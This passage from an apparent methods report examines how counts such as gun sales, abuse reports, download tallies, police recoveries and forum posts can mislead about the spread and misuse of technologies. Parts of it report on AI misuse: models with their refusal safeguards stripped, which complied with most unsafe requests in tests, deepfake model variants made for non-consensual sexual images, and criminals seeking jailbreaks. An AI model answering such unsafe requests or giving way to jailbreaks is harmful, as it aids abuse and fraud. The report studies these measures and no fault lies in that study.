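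The objection doesn't work as stated, because a steady fall in deaths would make the estimate of extra deaths too small. The midpoint of 2008–2015 is the end of 2011, 11 months before the months in question began, so the average for the whole period would be slightly higher than the level to expect in early 2013. Adding the years before 2008 would raise the average and make it a worse guide to 2013. Levine and McKnight also compared deaths with an expected trend, not just an average.

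However, the monthly counts that NRA-ILA published raise a better question about how many accidental deaths to expect in a normal winter. There were 64 in December 2012, followed by 57, 41, 47 and 37 from January to April, or 246 in all. If 57 to 66 of these were extra, the expected level was only 36 to 38 a month. None of the other months NRA-ILA mentions was that low. There were 50 deaths in November 2012, 59 that July and 69 in November 2011. NRA-ILA may have picked high months, and November is hunting season in much of the country, so these figures don't establish the normal winter level. But small changes in that level change the excess a lot, from 36 deaths if 42 a month were expected to 21 if 45 were, and only 1 if 49 were. The five-month window also includes the first 13 days of December, before the shooting.

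Two other findings support Levine and McKnight. Healy reports that they ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis for other periods where no effect should appear, and found no jump of similar size in any of them. The state comparison is also fairly safe from the objection, because a mistaken national baseline would affect states with small and large sales spikes alike. The evidence that accidents rose along with gun sales is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of deaths.

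### California's sales records

California keeps records that identify gun buyers, while the FBI has to destroy its own. Nearly every legal transfer of a gun in California, including gifts and private sales, must go through a licensed retailer, who checks the buyer's identity and sends the details to the state's Department of Justice. The department gives each buyer a permanent number, so researchers can tell a buyer's first handgun from later ones.

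Studdert and colleagues obtained records of all 2.9 million handgun acquisitions in California from January 2007 to February 2016. They studied two shootings, Sandy Hook and the attack of 2 December 2015 in which a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino. For each, they fitted a model to weekly acquisitions up to 13 weeks before the shooting and used it to predict later acquisitions from past sales and the season. The table shows how far actual acquisitions exceeded the prediction in the six weeks after each shooting.

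| | After Sandy Hook | After San Bernardino |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handguns | 25,705 | 27,413 |
| Increase, all buyers | 53% | 41% |
| Increase, first recorded handgun | 72% | 52% |
| Increase, repeat buyers | 35% | 29% |
| Increase, San Bernardino area | 50% | 85% |
| Increase, rest of California | 46% | 35% |

First-time buyers accounted for about 59 per cent of the extra handguns after Sandy Hook and 54 per cent after San Bernardino. These figures probably overstate the proportion of new gun owners, because a "first-time buyer" is anyone with no earlier handgun on record since 1995. That includes people who already had a rifle, a handgun acquired before then or one bought in another state.

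The estimates are quite uncertain. The 95 per cent prediction interval for extra handgun sales after Sandy Hook runs from 17,411 to 32,788. Sales had already been above the prediction for five weeks before the shooting, probably because of Obama's re-election on 6 November, so some of the extra handguns might have sold anyway. Sales returned to the expected level within seven or eight weeks. The extra handguns made up less than 10 per cent of a year's acquisitions in a state that probably holds over 30 million guns, so even a sharp rise in sales added very little to the total.

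California's figures are also much lower than the national estimate would suggest. About 12 per cent of Americans live in the state, so its proportional share of 3 million extra guns would be about 360,000. Doubling the 25,705 handguns to allow for rifles and shotguns gives only about 51,000. The national estimate covers a longer period, and California has stricter laws than most states, including a limit of one handgun per buyer every 30 days. These differences may explain the gap, although permit checks could account for some of it if the national total includes them.

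In *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms*, Laqueur, Kagawa and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of records to look for harm. They estimated that Californians acquired 36,142 extra handguns in the 11 weeks after the 2012 election, and then compared 499 cities. Cities with larger spikes had somewhat more gun injuries over the following year. The estimate for the whole state is about 290 extra injuries, but the confidence interval runs from 0 to 616. Cycling, machinery and traffic injuries, which extra handguns should not affect, showed no such pattern.

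They found no increase in gun deaths. But their simulations showed that the study had only about an even chance of detecting an injury effect of the size they estimated over a full year, and an effect on deaths would be harder to detect because deaths are rarer. The injury result was also no longer statistically significant when they estimated the spikes from weekly sales. The link from new guns to harm therefore remained uncertain, even with nearly complete purchase records.

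### Fear of crime and fear of a ban

A shooting can frighten people into buying a gun for protection, or persuade them to buy before the government restricts sales. The motive matters for the counterfactual because a rush to beat a ban may end when politicians drop the proposal, whereas fear of crime has no such deadline. Monthly totals of background checks can't separate the two motives, but details of which guns people bought, who bought them, where and when sometimes help.

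Massachusetts is an unusually clean case of buyers rushing to beat a ban. The state had banned "copies or duplicates" of certain semi-automatic rifles since 1998 without defining the phrase. On 20 July 2016, just over five weeks after a gunman attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida, the state's attorney general announced a definition that covered many popular rifles. No public debate preceded the announcement. Balakrishna and Wilbur (2021), in *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?*, studied the effect using the state's register, in which dealers must enter every sale.

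Research assistants sorted the best-selling rifles by whether the law classed them as assault weapons, and a machine-learning procedure helped find further sales of the same models. Balakrishna and Wilbur then used earlier sales, the date and the number of gun licences the state was issuing to predict what sales would have been without the announcement. Licences were useful for this because they take weeks to process, so the announcement could not have caused the ones issued just after it.

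Rifle sales rose more than twentyfold on the day, with no comparable rise in handgun or shotgun sales. Over five days people bought 1,349 more assault rifles than predicted, an increase of 560 per cent. Nearly all the extra buyers had bought guns before. Sales over the next three weeks were 211 below the prediction, so purchases brought forward from those weeks made up at most about a sixth of the surge. In 2017 assault-rifle sales were about 65 per cent lower than in comparable earlier periods.

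The jump began on the day of the announcement and involved only rifles, so a delayed reaction to Orlando explains it poorly. People worried about crime would presumably have bought handguns too. The surge added guns to the stock but hardly any new owners. If the register had recorded only total sales, a researcher might have applied California's 59 per cent and wrongly inferred hundreds of new owners.

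Handgun sales after the San Bernardino attack show more signs of fear of crime. They rose by 85 per cent in the surrounding area and by 35 per cent elsewhere in California, whereas after the distant Sandy Hook shooting the increases in those two areas were nearly equal. A threat of new federal laws would have applied to the whole state, so it can't easily explain the larger local increase after San Bernardino, though it could explain part of the increase elsewhere.

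In Econofact's *Catch-22?*, Levine and McKnight put more weight on politics. Of the mass shootings they examined, only Sandy Hook and San Bernardino produced large spikes in gun sales, of about 3 million and 1.7 million guns, and each spike lasted about as long as the debate over gun laws after the shooting. The Orlando attack apparently produced a larger weekly jump in "buy gun" searches than San Bernardino, but the jump faded quickly and no noticeable rise in sales followed. An index that counted searchers as buyers would have overstated Orlando's effect on gun sales and ranked it above San Bernardino's.

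The timing fits less well in California, where handgun sales had returned to the expected level about ten weeks before the Senate vote. This may be because the state already had strict laws, or because the buyers who followed the federal debate wanted rifles. A later surge occurred with little prospect of a ban. In Brookings' *Three million more guns*, the same economists estimate that Americans bought almost 3 million extra guns between March and June 2020, as the pandemic took hold and protests followed the killing of George Floyd. They attribute this mainly to fear for personal safety. The extra sales were about as large as those after Sandy Hook, so the size of a spike doesn't show why people bought guns.

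In the 2026 working paper *Friends and Firearms*, Huang and Yang use Facebook friendships to try to isolate the effect of personal alarm. They studied 95 mass shootings from 2021 to 2024, using mobile-phone location data to count weekly visits to 7,528 gun shops. For each shooting, they compared counties in the same state, all at least 500 kilometres from the scene, according to how many friendships linked them to it. Gun-shop visits rose by 1.0 to 1.9 per cent more in the better-connected counties. The difference peaked around the fifth week and then faded.

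Because the compared counties share a state government and much of the same news, fear of a ban should affect them about equally. The result is therefore better evidence that friends pass on alarm, although they may also pass on political worries. The percentages are small partly because they measure only the gap between more and less connected counties, and leave out any effect a shooting has on both. Huang and Yang also measured visits rather than purchases. Visits correlate strongly with background checks by state and month, but as with searches, a correlation from ordinary months may not hold when worried people look at guns without buying one.

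### When one person can open a million accounts

A gun buyer in California has to show identification, pay for the gun and wait ten days. Opening an online account may require none of this, so the number of accounts can be almost unrelated to the number of people.

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a person. In early 2026 it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the site's database exposed. Its *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 registrations each.

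The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner registered. The site set no limit on how quickly anyone could register agents, and if one person had used a script to register a million, the other owners would have averaged about 29. The figure of 17,000 isn't a reliable count of users either, because some owners may have signed up, looked around and never returned. Wiz also found that the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a human could post as one. The headline figure therefore didn't reliably measure the number of people or working AI agents involved.

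Researchers could still count owners, but only with access to the database. Those who had only the public total might have mistaken a rise in registrations caused by a few people running scripts for the spread of a new technology.

### From true cases to abuse reports

Abuse reports concern harmful use, which is often what people most want to know about after a shock. A simple formula connects the two:

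reports = true cases × detection rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of detected cases that someone passes on to the organisation keeping the count. Suppose there are 1,800 cases in a year, and a company notices 10 per cent of them and passes on half of those, making 90 reports. If it starts passing on every case it notices, reports double to 180 even though the number of cases hasn't changed.

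A public shock can easily raise both rates. Companies buy better detection tools, worried users complain more, and legislators make reporting compulsory. In 2025, for example, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 323 per cent more reports of child sex trafficking and 158 per cent more of online enticement, after a 2024 law required companies to report both. NCMEC acknowledges the law's effect in its *2025 CyberTipline Report* and considers the new trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a problem that already existed. AI laboratories' reports on misuse of their products depend on the same two rates.

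The formula leaves out reports that don't correspond to any case of the kind being counted. These add to the total, much as the attention effect A does in P = bD + A, and a single large sender can submit enough of them to dominate it. Just over 300 companies sent reports to NCMEC in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the total.

### NCMEC's AI-related reports

NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI in January 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Reports increased more than three-hundredfold in two years, but these counts alone don't show that AI-made abuse images increased by as much.

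The reporting form has one checkbox for generative AI. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form's technical documentation reserves it for files believed to be AI-generated, but that companies tick it for other reasons too. A company might tick it because it found a known photograph of a real child in data gathered to train a model, or because a user typed a request for illegal material and received nothing. Unless the company adds an explanation, all these reports look the same.

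In July 2025 the *New York Times* published NCMEC's figure for the first half of the year, 485,000 reports, under a headline about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. Other outlets and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. A Bloomberg investigation corrected it in January 2026, and also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon told the reporters that none of its reports concerned AI-made material. Nearly all came from an automatic tool that compared Amazon's training data with a database of known abuse images.

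Amazon also said it had deliberately set the tool to flag too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Many of the reports may therefore not have involved any abuse material. NCMEC could not check, because the reports included neither the files nor their digital fingerprints. Its officials said nobody could act on the reports.

For the whole of 2025, NCMEC attributes 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon and divides the others as follows:

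| What the other reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, with no text prompts in the report | over 145,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitative chat | over 3,000 |
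| Some connection with AI, but the report did not make clear what | over 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, but about 400,000 should remain after subtracting Amazon's share. Rounding in the two large totals may explain the difference.

The first row has about 7,000 reports, less than half a per cent of the 1.5 million, but treating that as the true scale of the problem would be just as wrong. The first three rows add up to the 182,000 reports that NCMEC describes as involving offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made material. Some of the 133,000 unclear reports may belong with them. These are all counts of reports, and one person can be the subject of several.

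Pfefferkorn concluded from the Bloomberg findings that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that there were very few reports of it. She was right that the Amazon figures showed no such increase, but she wrote before NCMEC had published its breakdown. Even without Amazon's reports, the figures in her letter show 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 from every sender in all of 2024. OpenAI sent 75,000 reports in that half-year. Much of the growth may therefore come from its growing user base or better detection, but the reports still include many attempts at misuse.

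The earlier growth is also hard to interpret. NCMEC added the option to mark files as AI-generated only in October 2023, so companies could use it for less than three months of that year, which had 4,700 AI-related reports. In 2024, Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports of all kinds. If it marked most of them as AI-related, they made up a large part of that year's 67,000 AI-related reports too.

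NCMEC's own review of the files provides firmer evidence of harm because it doesn't depend on how a company filled in the form. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children depicted in such material, often by offenders with direct access to them.

They also show how much the companies missed. Over the same three years, companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated. If NCMEC's staff agreed with every label, the companies had identified about 7 per cent of the AI-made files the staff found. The AI category included over a million reports about something else, while most of the AI-made files that NCMEC identified had arrived without the label.

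NCMEC's staff can classify only the files that reach them, and may not recognise the most realistic ones as AI-generated. Some people use open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. If they do this at home and share nothing online, there is no provider to notice the misuse, so the detection rate for such cases may be close to zero.

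## What do download counts reveal about who can use a technology?

People who run an open-weight model at home have usually downloaded it, and the site that hosted it may have counted the download. The same is true of design files for 3D-printed guns. Downloading a file is more deliberate than searching for its name, but someone who downloads it may never build a working gun or run the model. The download count may also be far from the number of people who have the file.

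### What a server counts

When someone clicks a download link, their computer sends a request to the host's server, which can log the time, the file and the internet address the request came from. The host chooses how to turn these entries into a download count. It may count every request or only completed transfers, and it may count repeated requests from one address separately or as a single download.

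The download total can exceed the number of people who downloaded the files, because people restart broken downloads, fetch new versions and save the same file on two computers, and because search engines and archivists collect files automatically. Journalists, researchers and police officers also download the files for work, and other people download them out of curiosity and never open them. In P = bD + A, repeated downloads raise b, the signal from each new holder, while automated downloads and those made only out of curiosity add to A.

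A download total can also understate how many people have a file, because anyone with a copy can post it on another site or pass it on by memory stick, and a whole group can use one copy. *Printing Violence* (2025), a paper from the American gun-control group Everytown, cites a survey that found more than 1,000 printed-gun designs in 2,100 places online, so one host's counter covers only part of the traffic. The paper also reports that a popular site claims over 15,000 downloads for one pistol design and over 11,000 for a part that makes a pistol fire automatically. These are the site's own figures, and its operators have an interest in making it look popular.

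### The first 3D-printed pistol

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, an American group that wanted to make gun control unenforceable, released the files for the first pistol that could be almost entirely 3D-printed. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then told the group to take the files down, but other sites already had copies, so the original count did not include later downloads.

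Some of the first people known to have made the pistol were reporters. Two journalists from the *Mail on Sunday*, a British newspaper, printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train, and an Israeli television crew took an assembled one into parliament. Attention can evidently lead people to make working guns as well as download the files. The pistol was a poor weapon that fired one shot at a time and broke after a few, and Everytown describes it as more of a theoretical threat than a practical one.

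*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) identifies 186 cases involving printed guns or parts between 2014 and August 2023, using news reports, police statements and social media. Of these, 164 were seizures and only eight involved someone firing a gun. The earliest was an arrest in Japan in mid-2014, a year after the files came out. There were fewer than ten cases a year through 2020, so there were at most 63 in the first seven years, or fewer than one for every 1,500 downloads in those two days in May 2013.

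That ratio is weak evidence of how many people made a gun. Federal law generally allows Americans to print one for their own use, and police have nothing to report when someone does so legally and quietly. One case can also involve several guns.

The catalogue grew sharply from 2021. Schaufelbühl and colleagues attribute this to better designs and easier file-sharing, but also to police forces publishing more reports, which journalists then picked up. The timing of their search may also have contributed, because they began collecting cases in February 2021 and could catch later reports as they appeared, but had to find earlier ones among whatever was still online. ZME Science's *3D printed ghost guns on the rise* reports 166 arrest cases in North America up to June 2023, whereas Schaufelbühl and colleagues have 110 cases of all kinds there up to August of that year.

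Terrorism cases are rarer, and fewer probably go unrecorded because they attract attention. Right-wing extremists were involved in at least 35 printed-gun cases worldwide between January 2017 and June 2024, with one a year up to 2019 and 11 in 2023. In 22 of the cases someone had tried to make or obtain a gun, and in 12 the suspects had only files. Britain had nine cases, more than any other country, but British prosecutors can treat possession of the files as a terrorism offence, so the same download might lead to a criminal case there and leave no record in the United States.

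### Police recoveries as a check on downloads

Police recoveries should be a better guide to working capability than downloads, because a recovered gun is at least a physical object. The largest American series comes from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which traces guns for police. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that police recovered and submitted 1,629 suspected privately made firearms, often called ghost guns because most have no serial number, in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, nearly a seventeenfold increase.

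ATF attributes the rise to both more guns and officers' growing awareness of them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and ATF has been teaching officers to recognise and report these weapons. It also believes that police hold many more than they submit. The detection rate and the reporting rate in the formula for abuse reports were both rising, so true cases must have grown by less than reports did.

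The category is also a mixture. It includes guns that people assemble from mail-order kits, guns with printed parts, and conversion devices, the small parts that make a gun fire automatically. A conversion device can't fire anything by itself, but US law classes it as a machine gun, so ATF counts it as a firearm. Subtracting these devices changes the recent trend:

| Year | All privately made firearms | Conversion devices | Remainder |
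|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total rose by 1 per cent in 2023, but the remainder fell by 11 per cent. The remainder is approximate, because ATF's breakdown by type of weapon shows fewer conversion devices than its annual counts do. A few large seizures may also affect the figures. North Dakota, one of the least populous states, accounts for 980 conversion devices from 2019 to 2023, almost as many as Texas, with 985.

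Printed guns make up a small part of the total, and their number has moved differently. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports Everytown figures for 20 cities that had tracked printed guns for five years. Police there recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024. The rise can't come from more cities joining the count, because the cities were the same throughout, but officers may have become better at spotting printed parts. Everytown also reports that recoveries of one leading manufacturer's kit guns have fallen by 43 per cent since 2022, when ATF began to require background checks and serial numbers for many kits. A flat total for ghost guns could therefore hide a shift from kits to printing.

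Counts that combine 3D-printed guns with other ghost guns also lead to mistakes in reporting. ZME Science puts seizures of 3D-printed guns in New York state at 637 in 2022. That figure very probably covers ghost guns of every kind, because the 20 cities in Everytown's data together recovered only about half as many 3D-printed guns two years later.

Series from other countries have similar problems. Canadian police seized 487 privately made guns in 2022 and 363 in 2023, according to Global News' *Untraceable 3D-printed ‘ghost guns’ seized, Toronto police charge suspect* (2026). Over the same two years, the number Ontario police submitted to the province's tracing programme rose from 63 to 213. The Ontario series counts guns submitted for tracing rather than guns seized, so its rise may largely reflect more thorough tracing. New Zealand police seized two printed guns in 2022 and 87 in 2025,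 according to Otago Daily Times' *'Definite increase'*, but they had also set up a specialist firearms team a few years earlier.

Anyone who measures diffusion by police buyback totals may count guns that were made only to be handed in. Schaufelbühl and colleagues describe an American who said he had earned $21,000 in gift cards by handing in printed guns and parts at a buyback, after spending about $50 on materials.

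### The killing of Brian Thompson

On 4 December 2024 a gunman shot dead Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a Manhattan street. Five days later police arrested Luigi Mangione with a pistol and silencer that they believe were made with a 3D printer (Gerut, 2024, *The killing of UnitedHealthcare’s CEO highlights a terrifying reality*). He has pleaded not guilty to federal charges (ABC News, 2025).

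The shooting qualifies as a salient event. Scientific American suggested that it might be the highest-profile American killing yet to involve an alleged ghost gun, and Everytown writes that many people first heard of printed guns because of it. CBS News reports that Mangione has become a sort of folk hero among online enthusiasts for printed guns. These reports concern awareness and attitudes. To show diffusion, a researcher would need a rise in downloads, printed guns or new makers beyond the existing trend.

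The increases that news reports usually mention came too early to show the shooting's effect. Police in New York City recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024, but only the last 27 days of 2024 followed the shooting. Gerut's article appeared eight days after the shooting and used recovery figures that ended in 2022.

For the period afterwards, Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, gives the New York police department's seizures of all ghost guns from 1 January to 10 August each year:

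| Year | Ghost guns seized by 10 August |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 304 |
| 2025 | 168 |
| 2026 | 199 |

Seizures fell by 45 per cent in the first year after the killing and then partly recovered. The police credit the broader decline to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers, and laws from 2022 and 2025 that restricted shipments into the city. They also say printed guns are still increasing, but Kriegstein's article includes no number for them.

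The total does set a limit on how fast printed guns could have grown. New York police seized 293 ghost guns of all kinds in 2025. If Everytown and the police count the same guns, printed ones can have risen from 123 to at most 293, or 2.4-fold, and only if kit guns had disappeared. The year before, they had risen 3.7-fold. Recoveries of printed guns in the city therefore grew more slowly after the shooting than before it. (The two sources may well count differently. For 2020, ABC News gives 150 ghost guns in the city and Kriegstein gives 10, so the increase by 2025 was either twofold or twenty-ninefold.)

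Wade's *Mass. police seized nearly 200 ghost guns in 2025* reports 196 ghost guns in Massachusetts that year and a 3 per cent decrease from 2024, but it is unclear whether the decrease refers to ghost guns or to all crime guns. National figures will also be hard to compare, because ATF changed its tracing system in August 2024, four months before the shooting, so that police could more easily report printed guns. That change alone might cause a rise in the national count for 2025.

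These figures neither support nor rule out the claim that the killing spread printed guns. Police may recover a gun years after someone made it, and they will never encounter most people who make guns legally. Daily download logs from the main file hosts for several months before and after the shooting would show whether downloads changed, although many of those downloads would come from people who had just seen the news.

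### Counting downloads of AI models

Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, says in its documentation that it measures a model's downloads by counting requests for a particular file, by default a small one that describes the model's settings. A model usually consists of many files, so counting requests for all of them would record one download many times. The count includes requests for information about the file as well as requests for the file itself. A program that checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add a download without transferring the model again. A company that restarts such a program 100 times a day can add 3,000 downloads in a month with one copy of the model.

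The site counts downloads differently for a file format popular on home computers, in which each file holds a complete version of the model. It counts every file, so a person who copies a collection of 12 versions adds 12 downloads. The figure on a model's page normally covers only the past 30 days, so it can fall while the number of people holding the model keeps rising.

The best-known count of harmful model downloads is *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute. They examined the public descriptions of image-generating models on two large sharing sites and found almost 35,000 variants adapted to depict an identifiable person. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. 96 per cent of the variants depicted women, from international celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many variants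 carried labels suggesting they were meant for making sexual images without consent.

The 15 million downloads came from fewer than 15 million people, because each variant depicts a particular person and a user who wants images of several people needs several variants. An average of 5 downloads per user would mean 3 million users, and an average of 50 would mean 300,000. Both averages are invented, but a tenfold difference between them is quite plausible. Download counts also don't show how many images anyone made, and they can leave out people who ran a model on a website without downloading it.

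The 35,000 variants are in some ways stronger evidence, though there are fewer of them. Somebody had to collect pictures of a real person and train each variant, so each one that works shows that its maker was able to do this. The total doesn't show how many people made them, since one person may have made hundreds.

Language models raise a similar question when someone removes their trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608 repositories of models with weakened safeguards. In his tests, 20 representative altered models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unaltered models. The alterations therefore tend to make models answer, but whether an answer would help anyone do harm depends on what the model knows and what the user can do with the answer.

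The count of 8,608 repositories overstates how many different models are available. More than half held models packaged for ordinary computers, and people often repackage the same altered model in several sizes. The top 5 per cent of providers accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads. A single popular upload can therefore add more to total downloads than hundreds of obscure ones, which a count of repositories would not show.

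### Scans of running installations

Scanning the internet measures working capability more closely than counting downloads does. A scanning company sends a short request to a very large number of public internet addresses and identifies software from the replies. A reply shows that the program is installed and running, neither of which a download can show.

OpenClaw, an AI agent program that people run on their own computers, became popular in January 2026. At the end of that month, Censys, an internet-scanning company, found more than 21,000 installations open to the public internet. The total number running could be much larger, because OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. A scan therefore finds mainly the installations whose owners changed that setting, often without realising the risk.

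Scans can also overcount, because one person may run several copies, an abandoned copy may keep responding for months, and security researchers set up decoys that imitate real software. Renaming can cause undercounts. OpenClaw changed its name twice within a few days that January, so a scan that recognised only one name would have missed installations that displayed another.

A public warning could also lower the scan count without reducing use. If half the owners of exposed copies respond by closing off access, the count halves. Downloads might rise in the same week as owners fetch the repaired version and curious readers try the program for the first time. The two counts would then move in opposite directions while the number of established users stayed the same.

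### From 100,000 downloads to harmful users

The following illustration starts with 100,000 recorded downloads of an imaginary tool and uses invented shares to show how the uncertainty grows from one step to the next.

| Step | Low assumption | Low result | High assumption | High result | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct people with a copy | 0.2 per download | 20,000 | 1.5 per download | 150,000 | 7.5 |
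| Working installations, one per person | 5% of people | 1,000 | 40% of people | 60,000 | 60 |
| Harmful users | 0.1% of installations | 1 | 2% of installations | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The low figure for people is based on the assumption that many downloads were repeats or automated requests, and the high figure on the assumption that copies from other sites and friends outnumbered the repeats. Each assumption differs by at most a factor of 20 between the two columns, but the final estimates differ by a factor of 1,200.

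If the errors in the three assumptions were independent, they would be unlikely to all fall at the same extreme. If they were also equally likely to be too high or too low in proportional terms, a researcher could combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms instead of multiplying the ranges. The result would run from about 4 to about 280 harmful users, still a seventyfold range. But after a public shock, the errors are probably not independent. A crowd of curious newcomers would include many people who never install the tool and few who intend harm, so the low assumptions about installation and intent would tend to be true together.

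Even if better server logs gave the exact number of people, the final estimate would still span a 160-fold range. Knowing the exact share of harmful users would help more, reducing the range to 60-fold, but server logs don't record what people did with the file. That share has to come from police files, abuse reports or what users write about themselves.

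## What can forum posts and traces in text show about actual use?

People who use a risky technology sometimes write about it on forums, where they ask for help, boast or sell things. Their posts can describe what they did and whether it worked, but they choose what to tell. Some technologies also leave traces in what people make with them. For instance, language models use certain words unusually often, and those words turn up in papers and legal documents written with their help. Such traces don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk, but they seldom show which tool the writer used or why.

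### The Cambridge study of cybercrime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied whether cybercriminals were actually using generative AI. They searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept every thread with at least one matching post, then dropped those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

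That figure includes every thread with at least one post matching the search terms, one of which was "model", a word with many other uses. It can therefore include threads that aren't about AI, and it doesn't measure how many people used AI.

The researchers sorted the threads with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content without being told the subjects in advance. It found 122 topics. Eleven were about AI, and none of those had more than 100 threads in any month. The researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 at random from within the topics. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about "vibe coding", describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

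Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest and little technical disruption. Forum members kept asking for free access to chatbots sold as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone reported doing anything useful with one. The apparent developers of one such product wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. People who could already program said that ordinary AI assistants saved them time, mostly on generic code and often in their day jobs. Novices benefited less because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong and already had ready-made scripts to copy. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software vulnerability.

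AI made more difference in schemes that already depended on automation and bulk content, such as spam websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, were hard to find and stopped working within days.

### Errors in sorting the threads

Hughes and colleagues checked the topic model against six AI boards on one forum, where it assigned no topic to 43.7 per cent of threads. If it missed the same share elsewhere, it would pick up only about 56 of every 100 threads about AI. The model is also a poor tool for early warning because it needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic. A new criminal method discussed in only nine threads would not have formed a topic.

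The language model did worse. The researchers asked it to give each thread one of five labels, including one for threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier and one for threads in which AI had changed how someone worked. It labelled 97.3 per cent of the threads "other" and gave 106 the barrier label. When the researchers read the threads, they found that the specific labels were almost always wrong, so they ignored them and treated all 2,603 selected threads as one group. Anyone who saw only the totals might have reported that AI had helped someone past a barrier in about one thread in a thousand.

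About 80 per cent of that group, or roughly 2,080 threads, did concern AI or vibe coding. The study gives no estimate of how many relevant threads the language model missed. If 2 per cent of the 95,292 threads it rejected were relevant, it missed about 1,900, nearly as many as it found.

The threads the language model selected were also unrepresentative. They were longer and mostly about programming, because that is what the researchers had asked for. The random samples contained other uses of AI that were far more common, none of which the model had selected. Without those samples, the study would have misrepresented what forum members were doing.

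### What the December 2025 cut-off missed

The main analysis can't show how criminals used models released after 10 December 2025. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and report that, from January 2026, forum members adopted Claude, Anthropic's model, for vibe coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. Most of this was still generic programming, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Hughes and colleagues still say they have no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026.

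For the extension, the researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which the language model had selected, so the sample consists mostly of the kind of thread that had earlier proved unrepresentative. The number of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026. This count supports the claim of wider adoption without relying on the language model's choices, but it can't show what people did with Claude.

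The extended sample contains 175,290 threads, 77,395 more than the original. Because the researchers sampled the whole period again, some of the additions may be older threads that the archive acquired after the first sample. If all of them dated from the last seven months, the monthly number of threads would have roughly quadrupled.

### Mentions of AI on Dread

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied a single site more simply, by counting words. They collected posts and comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum that people reach through Tor, from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of a fraud, from building technical capability to extracting and laundering the money. (These are steps in a crime, unlike the five stages of diffusion that run from awareness to harmful use.) They then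 searched for 32 AI-related terms:

| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 65,332 | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | 102,059 | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Technique | 171,290 | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | 16,645 | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution | 6,467 | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
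| Extraction | 11,231 | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

The first mention in the execution stage came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the extraction stage came at 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI enters the fraud economy through knowledge-sharing communities and reaches communities closer to the crime late, if at all.

The figures fit a simpler description at least as well, which is that people talk about AI on a board about hacking and rarely mention it elsewhere. That one board makes up the whole capability stage and accounts for 62 per cent of all AI mentions. If the execution community had mentioned AI at that board's rate, it would have had about 67 mentions instead of 3. At the rate of the data-acquisition communities it would have had about 6, and a count of 3 could easily differ from that by chance. AI also comes up about as often in identity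 forgery, which the study classes with the later stages, as it does in technique.

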